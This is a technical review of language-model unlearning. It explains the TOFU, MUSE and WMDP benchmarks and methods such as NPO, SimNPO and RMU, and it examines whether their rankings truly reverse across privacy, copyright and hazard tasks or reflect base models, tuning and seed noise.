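# Ranking reversals of language model unlearning methods across privacy, copyright and hazard tasks

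## Unlearning tasks and methods

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge and keeps everything else. It is needed for large language models, the text generators behind today's chatbots, because their training text, mostly taken from the web, contains private details, copyrighted books and technical material that could help someone prepare an attack. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and authors have gone to court over the use of their work. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending text is sure to work, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods are a cheaper substitute. Most of them give the finished model a short extra round of training that changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

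Researchers have proposed many unlearning methods and compare them on benchmarks, which are public tests with fixed data and scoring. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for running many methods under common conditions, identifies TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks. TOFU tests the removal of invented biographies, MUSE tests the removal of news articles and novels, and WMDP tests the removal of knowledge useful for weapons. A method that leads on one benchmark can trail on another, and explaining why requires knowing what material each benchmark targets and how each method removes it.

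The *forget set* is the data or knowledge that a method must remove. The *retain set* is the data or knowledge that the model must keep; some methods train on it, and most benchmarks also test on it. *Utility* is how well the model still does what it should after unlearning. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from the same starting point on the same data minus the forget set. When researchers can train one, it is the ideal result, because an unlearned model that behaves exactly like it has lost everything it learned from the forget set and nothing else. The retrained reference will still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, by luck or by inference from other things it has learned.

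### The tasks

Dorna and colleagues distinguish fine-grained tasks, which target particular training examples, from open-ended ones, which target a concept or ability without a complete list of the texts the model learned it from. (Some researchers reserve the term *untraining* for the first kind.) TOFU and MUSE are fine-grained, and WMDP is open-ended. In TOFU and MUSE, experimenters first add the knowledge to be unlearned by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a small body of text), while in WMDP they use models as their developers released them.

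For *TOFU*, the first of these benchmarks, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 pairs in all. To vary the biographies and keep GPT-4's own habits from shaping them, they fixed attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations in advance and drew words for the book titles from a catalogue of real books. Because the authors are invented, they cannot have appeared in the data used for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. The experimenters therefore know that the question-answer pairs are the only source of what the model has to forget. They fine-tune a model on all 200 authors for five epochs (passes through the data), then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The set-up represents the case of a private person who appears on a single web page and wants to be removed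 from the model.

Two numbers come out of a TOFU run. The first, *model utility*, draws on three sets of questions at increasing distance from the forget set: the remaining fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set Maini and colleagues measure the probability of the right answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the right one (a standard score named ROUGE), and a quantity that they call the truth ratio. For a question $q$ it is

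$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $A$ is a set of five wrong answers in the same style, $P(a\mid q)$ is the probability of an answer given the question, and the exponent, one over the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), stops long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. A ratio near zero means that the model strongly favours the truth. For the utility score the ratio enters as $\max(0,1-R_{\text{truth}})$, so that higher is better. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, and a harmonic mean falls close to zero as soon as any one of them does.

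The second number, *forget quality*, compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test takes the two models' truth ratios on the forget-set questions and converts the largest gap between their cumulative distributions into a p-value. A high p-value means that the test does not detect a difference between the models, which TOFU counts as good forgetting. The same p-value on two splits does not indicate the same closeness to the reference, because the forget sets range from 40 to 400 questions and a test with more questions detects smaller gaps.

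*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two collections of real copyrighted text instead of invented text. MUSE-News consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, split at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set that no model trains on. MUSE-Books has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and pages from a fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia as its retain set, so the model must forget the novels but retain what other people have written about them. The starting model for News was released before the articles were published, and the pretraining data of the starting model for Books excluded the novels, so neither model had been trained on the text it would later have to forget. For each collection, Lee and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the starting model on the forget and retain sets together, which produces the model to unlearn, and another on the retain set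 alone, which produces the retrained reference.

Lee and colleagues list six properties that an unlearned model should have. To test for *verbatim memorisation*, they give the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and use ROUGE to score how closely its continuation matches the original. To test for *knowledge memorisation*, they ask questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same passages and score the answers with ROUGE. They measure utility with the same question-answering score on the retain set. Two further properties concern how utility changes as the forget set grows and as removal requests arrive one after another.

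The remaining property is privacy: nobody should be able to tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. Lee and colleagues test this with a membership inference attack, a procedure that guesses from a model's predictions whether a given text was in its training data. Their attack looks at the least likely tokens of a text, because a model seldom finds any token very surprising in a text that it has trained on. The AUC of the attack measures how well it separates forget-set texts from holdout texts, with 0.5 meaning pure guesswork. The score is

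$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}})-\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}$$

with $f_{\text{unlearn}}$ the unlearned model and $f_{\text{retrain}}$ the retrained reference. Zero is ideal. A large negative value means that the forget set still looks familiar to the model. A large positive value means *over-unlearning*: the method has pushed the model further from the forget set than a model that never saw it would be, and the texts stand out because they look stranger than unseen ones. An attacker can exploit either.

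WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a *hazard task*, one whose target is dangerous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. (The first release, in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, had 4,157 questions and an earlier method named CUT, so figures from early 2024 may come from a different version of the test.) Because publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, the specialists wrote about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, lies next to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. A low score suggests that a model lacks what an attacker would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, since it may know the components without being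 able to combine them.

Li and colleagues use the questions only for testing. For unlearning, they train on the research papers from which the specialists wrote the biology questions, and on passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that cover the same topics as the cybersecurity questions. They want a method that can remove a whole field of knowledge by training on a limited sample of it. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles not specifically related to either subject. They also gathered retain sets on harmless biology and computing but did not use them in their own experiments. They test chemistry knowledge but do not try to remove it, because they were unsure whether removal would be worth the damage to general ability.

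Li and colleagues score a model by taking whichever of the letters A to D it rates most likely as its answer, without showing it any worked examples. The target after unlearning is 25%, the score from guessing, whereas TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's privacy score reward closeness to a retrained reference. WMDP has no such reference because making one would require pretraining a commercial-scale model again on filtered text. For utility, Li and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many school and university subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades multi-turn conversation. MMLU's sections on virology and computer security cover *adjacent knowledge*, which is close in subject to the forget set but which the model must keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the WMDP documents with Wikitext and measures utility on MMLU.

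| Task | Forget set | Retain set | Model before unlearning | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 fictitious authors (1%, 5% or 10%) | The other fictitious authors | Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on all 200 authors | Yes |
| MUSE-News | BBC articles, 0.8 million tokens | Other BBC articles, 1.6 million tokens | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on both sets | Yes |
| MUSE-Books | Harry Potter novels, 1.1 million tokens (3.3 million elsewhere in the same paper) | Fan encyclopedia, 0.5 million tokens | ICLM-7B, fine-tuned on both sets | Yes |
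| WMDP | Biology papers and GitHub passages | Wikitext | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B or Mixtral-8x7B, as released | No |

### Raising the loss on the forget set

Most methods fit one template. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a text $y$ after a prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ the same probability under the original model, before unlearning. Let $D_f$ be the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, state the problem as

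$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples, $\ell_f$ is a forget loss, $\ell_r$ is a retain loss, and $\lambda\ge 0$ sets how much the second counts against the first. The usual retain loss is the one that models minimise in ordinary training, $\ell_r=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is small when the model finds the retain text likely. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

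**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training run backwards, with no retain term at all:

$$\ell_{\text{GA}}=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The method makes every text in the forget set less and less likely. Because its loss is logarithmic, the loss goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. Training can therefore always lower the loss further, and it does so by changing weights that the model's other abilities also depend on.

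**Gradient difference** adds the ordinary retain loss. With $L(D)$ for the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over a set $D$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{diff}}=-L(D_f)+L(D_r)$$

Gradient difference trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set and higher probability to the retain set in the same run. Maini and colleagues sample one retain example for each forget example, so the compute required grows with the size of the forget set rather than the whole dataset.

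A **KL retain term** protects the retained material in another way. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. For a retain text $s$ of $|s|$ tokens, the term is

$$\ell_{\text{KL}}=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=2}^{|s|}\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{<i})\big)$$

where $s_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$ and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. It holds the model's predictions on retain text close to what they were before unlearning. The ordinary retain loss can go on teaching the model the retain set, while the KL term only preserves what was there, mistakes included. Lee and colleagues attach both to other methods and mark the combinations with subscripts: GDR for the ordinary loss (gradient descent on the retain set) and KLR for the KL term. A newer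 paper, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), offers the KL term or a squared difference of log-probabilities as its retain loss.

**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, deals with the missing floor. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it as a drop-in replacement for the gradient ascent loss:

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right)$$

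Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\beta>0$ is a constant that Lee and colleagues set to 0.1. NPO lowers the probability of forget texts relative to the original model and eases off as they become unlikely. The second form of the loss shows why there is a floor: as the ratio goes to zero, so does the loss. The easing off appears in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, which is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

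$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_0(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

At the first step the two models are identical, so $w$ equals 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. Suppose that after some training each token of a 50-token answer has become about 1.6 times less likely. The whole answer is then about ten billion times less likely, and with $\beta=0.1$ the weight has dropped to about 0.18. With a smaller $\beta$ the weight falls more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

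**SimNPO** starts from a complaint about the yardstick. Fan and colleagues argue that distance from the original model is a poor guide to how much unlearning a text still needs. Some forget texts were never well memorised, and NPO may go on driving them down while others, which the model knows nearly by heart, get too little of the effort. They also point out that the brake does no work early on, since $w$ starts at 1 for every example. Their loss drops the original model:

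$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

with $|y|$ the length of the text in tokens and $\gamma\ge 0$ an optional margin. SimNPO lowers the probability of forget texts according to how likely they are now, per token, whatever they were at the start. The literature calls $\pi_0$ the "reference model", an unlucky name here: it is the model that still holds the forget set, whereas the retrained reference never saw it.

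### Preferring other answers

The methods so far say what the model should stop producing and leave open what should take its place. Refusal training fills the gap. Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer" and minimise

$$L_{\text{idk}}=L(D_r)+L(D_f^{\text{idk}})$$

where $D_f^{\text{idk}}$ is the set of forget questions with refusals as their answers. Dorna and colleagues label this **IdkNLL**, after the negative log-likelihood, another name for the ordinary training loss. It teaches the model to decline questions about the forget set, and nothing in the loss acts directly on the true answer.

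**IdkDPO** does act on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred, $y_w$, and one that they rejected, $y_l$. For unlearning, $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ the true answer:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

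The DPO objective raises the probability of the refusal, $y_w$, and lowers that of the true answer, each relative to the original model. Removing the $y_w$ term leaves NPO, up to a constant factor, which is how NPO's inventors derived it. Maini and colleagues tried the DPO objective on TOFU, found it unstable and hard to optimise, and settled on the simpler loss above. AltPO, a related method in Dorna and colleagues' collection, replaces the refusals with plausible invented answers.

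Maini and colleagues note that refusals make unlearning harder to measure. If a model always declines to talk about someone, we can't tell from its answers whether it still has the information. TOFU's truth ratio partly avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities the model assigns to true and false answers, whether or not the model would ever write either.

**UNDIAL** prefers other answers without naming any. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *UNDIAL* (2024) takes the original model's logits $z_0$ at each position of a forget text, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next, and trains the model to match the result:

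$$\ell_{\text{UNDIAL}}=\sum_t H\big(\text{softmax}(z_0-\gamma\,e_{x_t}),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$, $e_{x_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions, but with the memorised token's probability lowered. The probability removed from that token is shared among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, so the replacement is the token the model ranked next. Because this target is fixed, training has a definite stopping point, and the paper attributes the method's stability under longer training to the fixed target.

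### Disturbing internal activations

All the losses above look at the model's output. **Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, works further in. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations or hidden state. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the hidden state at a chosen layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ the same in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

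$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\!\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then left alone, $c$ sets how large the new activations should be, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $\alpha$ weighs the second part against the first. RMU steers the model's hidden state on forget-set text towards one large meaningless vector and keeps it in place on retain text.

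Li and colleagues observed that when activations in an early layer are inflated, later layers cannot use them. They compute the loss at a single layer and update the weights of only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models. To remove two subjects, they alternate between updates on biology and updates on cybersecurity. The loss does not use questions, answers or next-token probabilities, so the forget set can be a collection of documents. The choice of layer matters, as do $c$ and $\alpha$. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer, the layers to update and the steering strength as separate settings to tune, so two papers that both report "RMU" may have run rather different procedures.

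### Editing weights by subtraction

**Task vectors** turn the problem round: first make the model know the forget set even better, then go the other way. Lee and colleagues fine-tune the original model further on the forget set until it overfits, which moves its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{reinforce}}$. The difference between the two is the task vector, and the unlearned weights are

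$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}}=\theta_0-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{reinforce}}-\theta_0)$$

with $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. The method moves the weights away from the direction in which further study of the forget set would take them. It rests on the hope that this direction has to do with the forget set and little else.

Who's Harry Potter, named after the novels it was meant to remove, applies the same subtraction to predictions and leaves the original weights unchanged. At each step, it takes the original model's next-token probabilities and subtracts $\alpha$ times the amount by which the overfitted model's probabilities exceed them. This lowers the probability of words that further training on the novels made more likely. Lee and colleagues run both subtraction methods without a retain term because neither has an unlearning loss to add it to.

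### How researchers run the methods

Every method has a setting that controls how strongly it unlearns, such as the number of epochs or the value of $\alpha$, and comparisons between methods depend on how experimenters choose it. Maini and colleagues run each method for five epochs. Lee and colleagues stop gradient ascent and NPO, with or without a retain term, at the first epoch in which utility falls below that of the retrained reference, or at the tenth epoch if it never does. They choose $\alpha$ for the subtraction methods by a similar rule.

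The same method name can also refer to different versions. Lee and colleagues report NPO both without a retain term and with each one, while Fan and colleagues use "NPO" for the version that includes the ordinary retain loss. Dorna and colleagues found that, when they began, RMU existed only for WMDP, NPO had one formulation on TOFU and another on MUSE, and nobody had implemented UNDIAL on any of the three benchmarks. Their framework implements nine methods (gradient ascent, gradient difference, IdkNLL, IdkDPO, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, UNDIAL and AltPO) in one codebase.

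## What counts as a ranking reversal

A ranking reversal involves two methods and two tasks: one method beats the other on the first task and loses to it on the second, both times by more than noise could produce. Write $m_t(A)$ for the score of method $A$ on task $t$, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. Methods $A$ and $B$ reverse between tasks 1 and 2 if

$$m_1(A)-m_1(B)>\epsilon_1\quad\text{and}\quad m_2(A)-m_2(B)<-\epsilon_2$$

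where $\epsilon_t$ is the largest gap that chance would plausibly open between two equally good methods on task $t$. Only the direction of each gap carries over between tasks, because the units differ: there is no sensible way to compare a lead of 0.05 in TOFU's model utility with a lead of five percentage points on WMDP's questions. The definition also needs one named measure per task. A method that forgets more than its rival but keeps less, on the same task, has struck a different trade-off, which is not a reversal between tasks.

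Some of the noise comes from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Suppose an experimenter runs both methods from the same $k$ seeds and records the gap each time. If $s_t$ is the standard deviation of those gaps, the usual 95% threshold is

$$\epsilon_t=c_k\,\frac{s_t}{\sqrt{k}}$$

with $c_k$ equal to 4.3 for three seeds, 2.8 for five and close to 2 for many. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) has figures that fit this formula. It compares SimNPO on TOFU with and without an extra loss term, over three seeds. The extra term raises the overall unlearning score by 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 0.007 and the gain is far above it. The term also slows the return of the forgotten answers when an attacker retrains the model on a tenth of the forget set. That improvement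 is 0.101 on the paper's measure of recovery, but with a standard deviation of 0.032 the threshold is 0.08, and the margin is much thinner.

Running a method with several seeds does not measure the noise that comes from having few test questions. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, so a single answer can move an average by 2.5 points.

### Agreement between whole rankings

A table of $n$ methods contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and Kendall's tau sums up how many of them two tasks put in the same order. In the version that *Active Learning Over Multiple Domains in Natural Language Tasks* (2022) sets out,

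$$\tau=\frac{n_c-n_d}{n_c+n_d}$$

where $n_c$ counts the pairs in the same order on both tasks, $n_d$ counts the pairs in opposite orders, and a tie adds one half to each count. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0.

In an invented example, task 1 ranks four methods P, Q, R, S from best to worst, and task 2 ranks them Q, P, S, R. Two of the six pairs, P–Q and R–S, flip and four do not, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. If the gap between P and Q on task 2 is within the noise, that pair should count as a tie, and tau rises to 0.5. Tau is a crude measure with so few methods, because two random rankings of four methods have a tau of 0.33 or higher in 9 of 24 cases.

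Tau also gives every pair the same weight. It would be 0.67 if task 2 had produced Q, P, R, S, which changes the winner, or P, Q, S, R, which swaps only the bottom two. A change of winner matters most to someone who has to choose one method and use it everywhere. A swap lower in the table doesn't affect that choice, but if it is real, it is equally good evidence that the task affects the two methods differently.

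A change in the order of two methods is often within noise. In *Unmerge* (2026), NegGrad+ and Random Label swap places between a single run and the average of three, and the paper rightly describes the swap as within noise. *Unmerge* applies a looser standard to its own method. One variant averages 0.937 against 0.926 for a rival, SalUn, and the paper lists that order among those that hold across the repeated runs. SalUn's score has a standard deviation of about 0.036 across seeds, so three runs cannot establish a lead of 0.011 unless the seeds move both methods' scores together.

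### Base models that come with the benchmark

To attribute a reversal to the task, a study has to change the task and hold the rest fixed: the starting model, the loss that each method's name refers to, the effort spent on tuning and, as far as possible, the amount of utility that each method gives up. Published comparisons rarely keep the starting model fixed. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, test TOFU on Llama-3.2-1B, MUSE-News on Llama-2-7B and WMDP on Zephyr-7B. These pairings are understandable because each benchmark has its own requirements for the starting model, but they mean that changing the benchmark also changes the model, and sometimes the kind of model. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) points out that TOFU normally uses instruction-tuned models, while MUSE uses plain pretrained models and gives them a few worked examples before simpler questions. It suggests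 that TOFU may be harder because further training disrupts instruction-tuned models more easily.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' results contain what looks like a reversal. They sample several answers to each question and score the most revealing one, so lower is better. With eight samples, NPO leaks less than gradient difference on TOFU (0.476 against 0.570) but more on MUSE-News (0.67 against 0.50). This doesn't establish that NPO copes badly with news, because the base model and the scoring also changed between the two comparisons. The TOFU score measures whether the answer implies the true one, while the MUSE-News score is ROUGE. Utility differs too. On TOFU the two methods score about the same on the retain set (0.369 and 0.364), but on MUSE-News NPO scores 0.30 and gradient difference only 0.21. Gradient difference may leak less news simply because it damaged the model more.

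How much can the base model do by itself? Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, provide a direct answer, because they run six methods on TOFU with two base models. Their measure is extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from a short opening. They also deal with unequal damage. After unlearning, they blend the new weights $\theta$ with the original ones $\theta_0$ as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta$, and choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps retain-set extraction strength close to its original level. The methods then stand at roughly equal retention, and only forgetting remains to compare. For the removal of 1% of the authors, the results (lower is better, rank in brackets) are these:

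| Method | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.126 (1) | 0.254 (5) |
| Gradient ascent with KL retain term | 0.212 (2) | 0.052 (2) |
| Gradient difference | 0.345 (3) | 0.029 (1) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.375 (4) | 0.133 (3) |
| RMU | 0.468 (5) | 0.509 (6) |
| Refusal training | 0.600 (6) | 0.239 (4) |

Six of the 15 pairs flip, and tau is 0.20. For the removal of 5% of the authors, tau is 0.33, and gradient ascent falls from first place on Phi-1.5 to last on Llama-2-7B. For 10%, tau is 0.07, which is almost no agreement. A study that paired Phi-1.5 with one benchmark and Llama-2-7B with another could have attributed any of these swaps to the task, even though the task here was the same throughout. The reversals do depend on the measure. On paraphrased versions of the 1% answers, NPO drops only from first to third. Some of the flips may also be noise, since the table doesn't report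 variation across seeds and a few gaps are tiny.

The top rank is steadier in a newer and larger comparison. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) run seven methods on TOFU with six base models from the Llama and Qwen families and combine forgetting and retention into one score. BS-T, one of several methods that reweight gradient ascent, comes first on all six models, but second place varies. LUNAR, which steers the model towards refusals, beats WGA, another reweighted form of gradient ascent, by 7.29 to 6.75 on Llama-3.2-1B but loses to it by 7.36 to 8.21 on the larger Llama-3.2-3B. Yang and colleagues use different base models for the other benchmarks, as do Reisizadeh and colleagues. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) is an exception because it runs the same models on several benchmarks.

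### Formulations and tuning

Differences in formulation can also look like a ranking reversal. NPO, for example, has separate versions on TOFU and MUSE. If only one version has a retain term, the other will tend to lose more utility, and a drop in rank between the two benchmarks could come from the missing term rather than from the use of news or novels. NPO always includes the ordinary retain loss in the common codebase of Dorna and colleagues. For RMU, the settings vary. Wang and colleagues apply it at the ninth layer of Phi-1.5 with a steering strength of 4, and at the 21st layer of Llama-2-7B with a strength of 2. Dorna and colleagues search over strengths of 1, 10 and 100.

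Tuning is harder to equalise. Dorna and colleagues allot each method 27 trials on TOFU, though their printed grids hold between 20 and 27 combinations, and choose the best trial by forgetting and utility. They exclude privacy because their privacy scores require a retrained reference model, which a developer would not have in practice. This is about as fair as published comparisons get, but it covers only one benchmark and one base model, so it cannot show whether rankings reverse between tasks.

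Yang and colleagues cover all three benchmarks, but their tuning is less even. They do seven runs per method on TOFU, then carry the best settings over to WMDP and MUSE and add five more runs there. They report that good settings often fail to transfer between datasets or models, but that starting from the carried-over settings is still better than starting from scratch. This could distort a comparison if settings transfer better for some methods than for others. A method whose settings transfer poorly will appear to work well on TOFU and poorly on news, when a fresh search on news might have improved its results.

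Their results also suggest how large that effect could be. They propose a cheaper way to finish the search: take the original model and two unlearned ones that differ only in their seed, and look for the best blend of the three sets of weights. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, this lifts gradient difference from 5.64 to 7.78 on the combined score. Ordinary tuning had left it last of seven. When every method gets the same treatment, it finishes fourth, ahead of LUNAR, SimNPO and NPO. The task, the base model and the loss are all unchanged, and a better search has reordered the table. (A language model that grades the quality of the text still puts gradient difference last, so the improvement is not one that a user would welcome.)

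### Seeds

Few researchers repeat the runs behind their tables, and those who do often repeat only part of the experiment. On TOFU and MUSE, chance can affect both the fine-tuning that puts the forget set into the model and the unlearning that takes it out. Researchers who download a benchmark's ready-made model can vary only the unlearning. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) varies the fine-tuning by training Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU from five different seeds, then unlearns 1% of the authors from each copy. For some methods, including gradient ascent, results from individual copies span nearly the whole possible range of both model utility and forget quality, so testing on one copy can make such a method look excellent or useless.

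The spread also depends on how long a method runs. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats its experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model over four seeds and finds that confidence intervals are narrow in the first few unlearning steps, then widen steadily. A noise estimate from short runs on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the noise in long runs on another.

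Papers often repeat runs for only one side of a comparison. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reruns its own method from three unlearning seeds and reports small deviations, such as ROUGE scores on TOFU's retain set of 0.794 ± 0.008 on one model and 0.857 ± 0.018 on another. This is good evidence that the method is stable, but it is not enough to rank the method against its rivals, which have no repeats in those tables and may be less stable. Where a table has no repeats for any method, close scores should count as ties. Dorna and colleagues' first and second places on TOFU, SimNPO at 0.53 and RMU at 0.52, are clear candidates for a tie.

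### A test for reported reversals

In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to give an uncertainty estimate with their utility scores and to fix the thresholds for success before they look at the results. The same discipline suits claims about reversals. A case counts as a reversal if the gap between two methods, on a named measure for each task, changes direction and exceeds the noise both times. Without repeated seeds, the gaps should at least be large compared with the spreads that other studies report for the same methods. The task is a credible cause if the comparison also meets four conditions:

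1. Both tasks use the same base model, or the order within each task holds across several base models.
2. Each method has the same loss on both tasks, including the retain term.
3. Each method gets a comparable search for settings on each task, and the experimenters choose the final model by a comparable rule.
4. The two methods keep similar utility, or the experimenters compare forgetting at matched utility.

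Almost no published comparisons meet all four conditions. A reversal that fails one of them can still be a real difference between the two tables, and it is still a reason not to choose a method based on a single benchmark. But its cause remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with that condition met.

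## Weapons knowledge compared with author profiles and copyrighted text

RMU is known for its results on removing hazardous knowledge, the task Li and colleagues designed it for. On Zephyr-7B, it cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Of the three older methods in the same comparison, SCRUB came closest on biology, but it left accuracy at 43.8% and lowered MMLU by seven points. Li and colleagues did not run gradient difference, and NPO and SimNPO appeared only after their paper, so this early 2024 result does not show how RMU compares with the methods researchers use on author profiles and books.

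### SimNPO and NPO on three benchmarks

Fan and colleagues ran SimNPO and NPO on TOFU, MUSE and the biology part of WMDP. They added gradient difference on TOFU and MUSE, and RMU on WMDP alone. Their TOFU and WMDP results are these:

| Method | TOFU 5%: forget quality | TOFU 5%: utility | TOFU 10%: forget quality | TOFU 10%: utility | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 65% | 59% |
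| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 26% | 48% |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 26% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 | not run | not run |
| RMU | not run | not run | not run | not run | 32% | 57% |

SimNPO leads on TOFU, but by less than the forget quality suggests, because a large difference between p-values near 1 can reflect a small difference between distributions. On the 5% forget set, which has 200 questions, the standard approximation for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test converts SimNPO's p-value of 0.99 to a largest gap of about 0.045 between the two cumulative distributions, and NPO's 0.79 to a gap of about 0.065. SimNPO's lead over NPO amounts to about four questions. Gradient difference, with a gap of about 0.32, is far from the retrained reference. On the 10% forget set, SimNPO and NPO are only about three questions apart, and SimNPO's clearer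 advantage is in utility. The 5% figures are averages over five runs, but Fan and colleagues give no spread.

On MUSE, SimNPO scores higher than NPO on retain-set questions, by 2 points on news and 25 on books.

The WMDP results are less favorable to NPO and SimNPO. Both reduce biology accuracy to the level of guessing, while RMU stops six points above it, but they lose more general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and the original model scores 34 points above that. RMU keeps 32 of those points, SimNPO 23 and NPO 19. Fan and colleagues call SimNPO's shortfall slight, which understates the loss of about a third of the original model's margin over guessing.

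They attribute RMU's advantage to where it trains, since RMU changes only three layers while they let NPO and SimNPO change the whole model. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, confined all their WMDP methods to RMU's layers, and their results suggest that the choice of layers does not explain the advantage on its own and that the retain term matters at least as much. Without its retain data, RMU's MMLU score fell to 25.5%, about what guessing would give. SimNPO on the same layers, also without retain data, scored 27.1% on biology and 47.4% on MMLU, about the same as the whole-model version.

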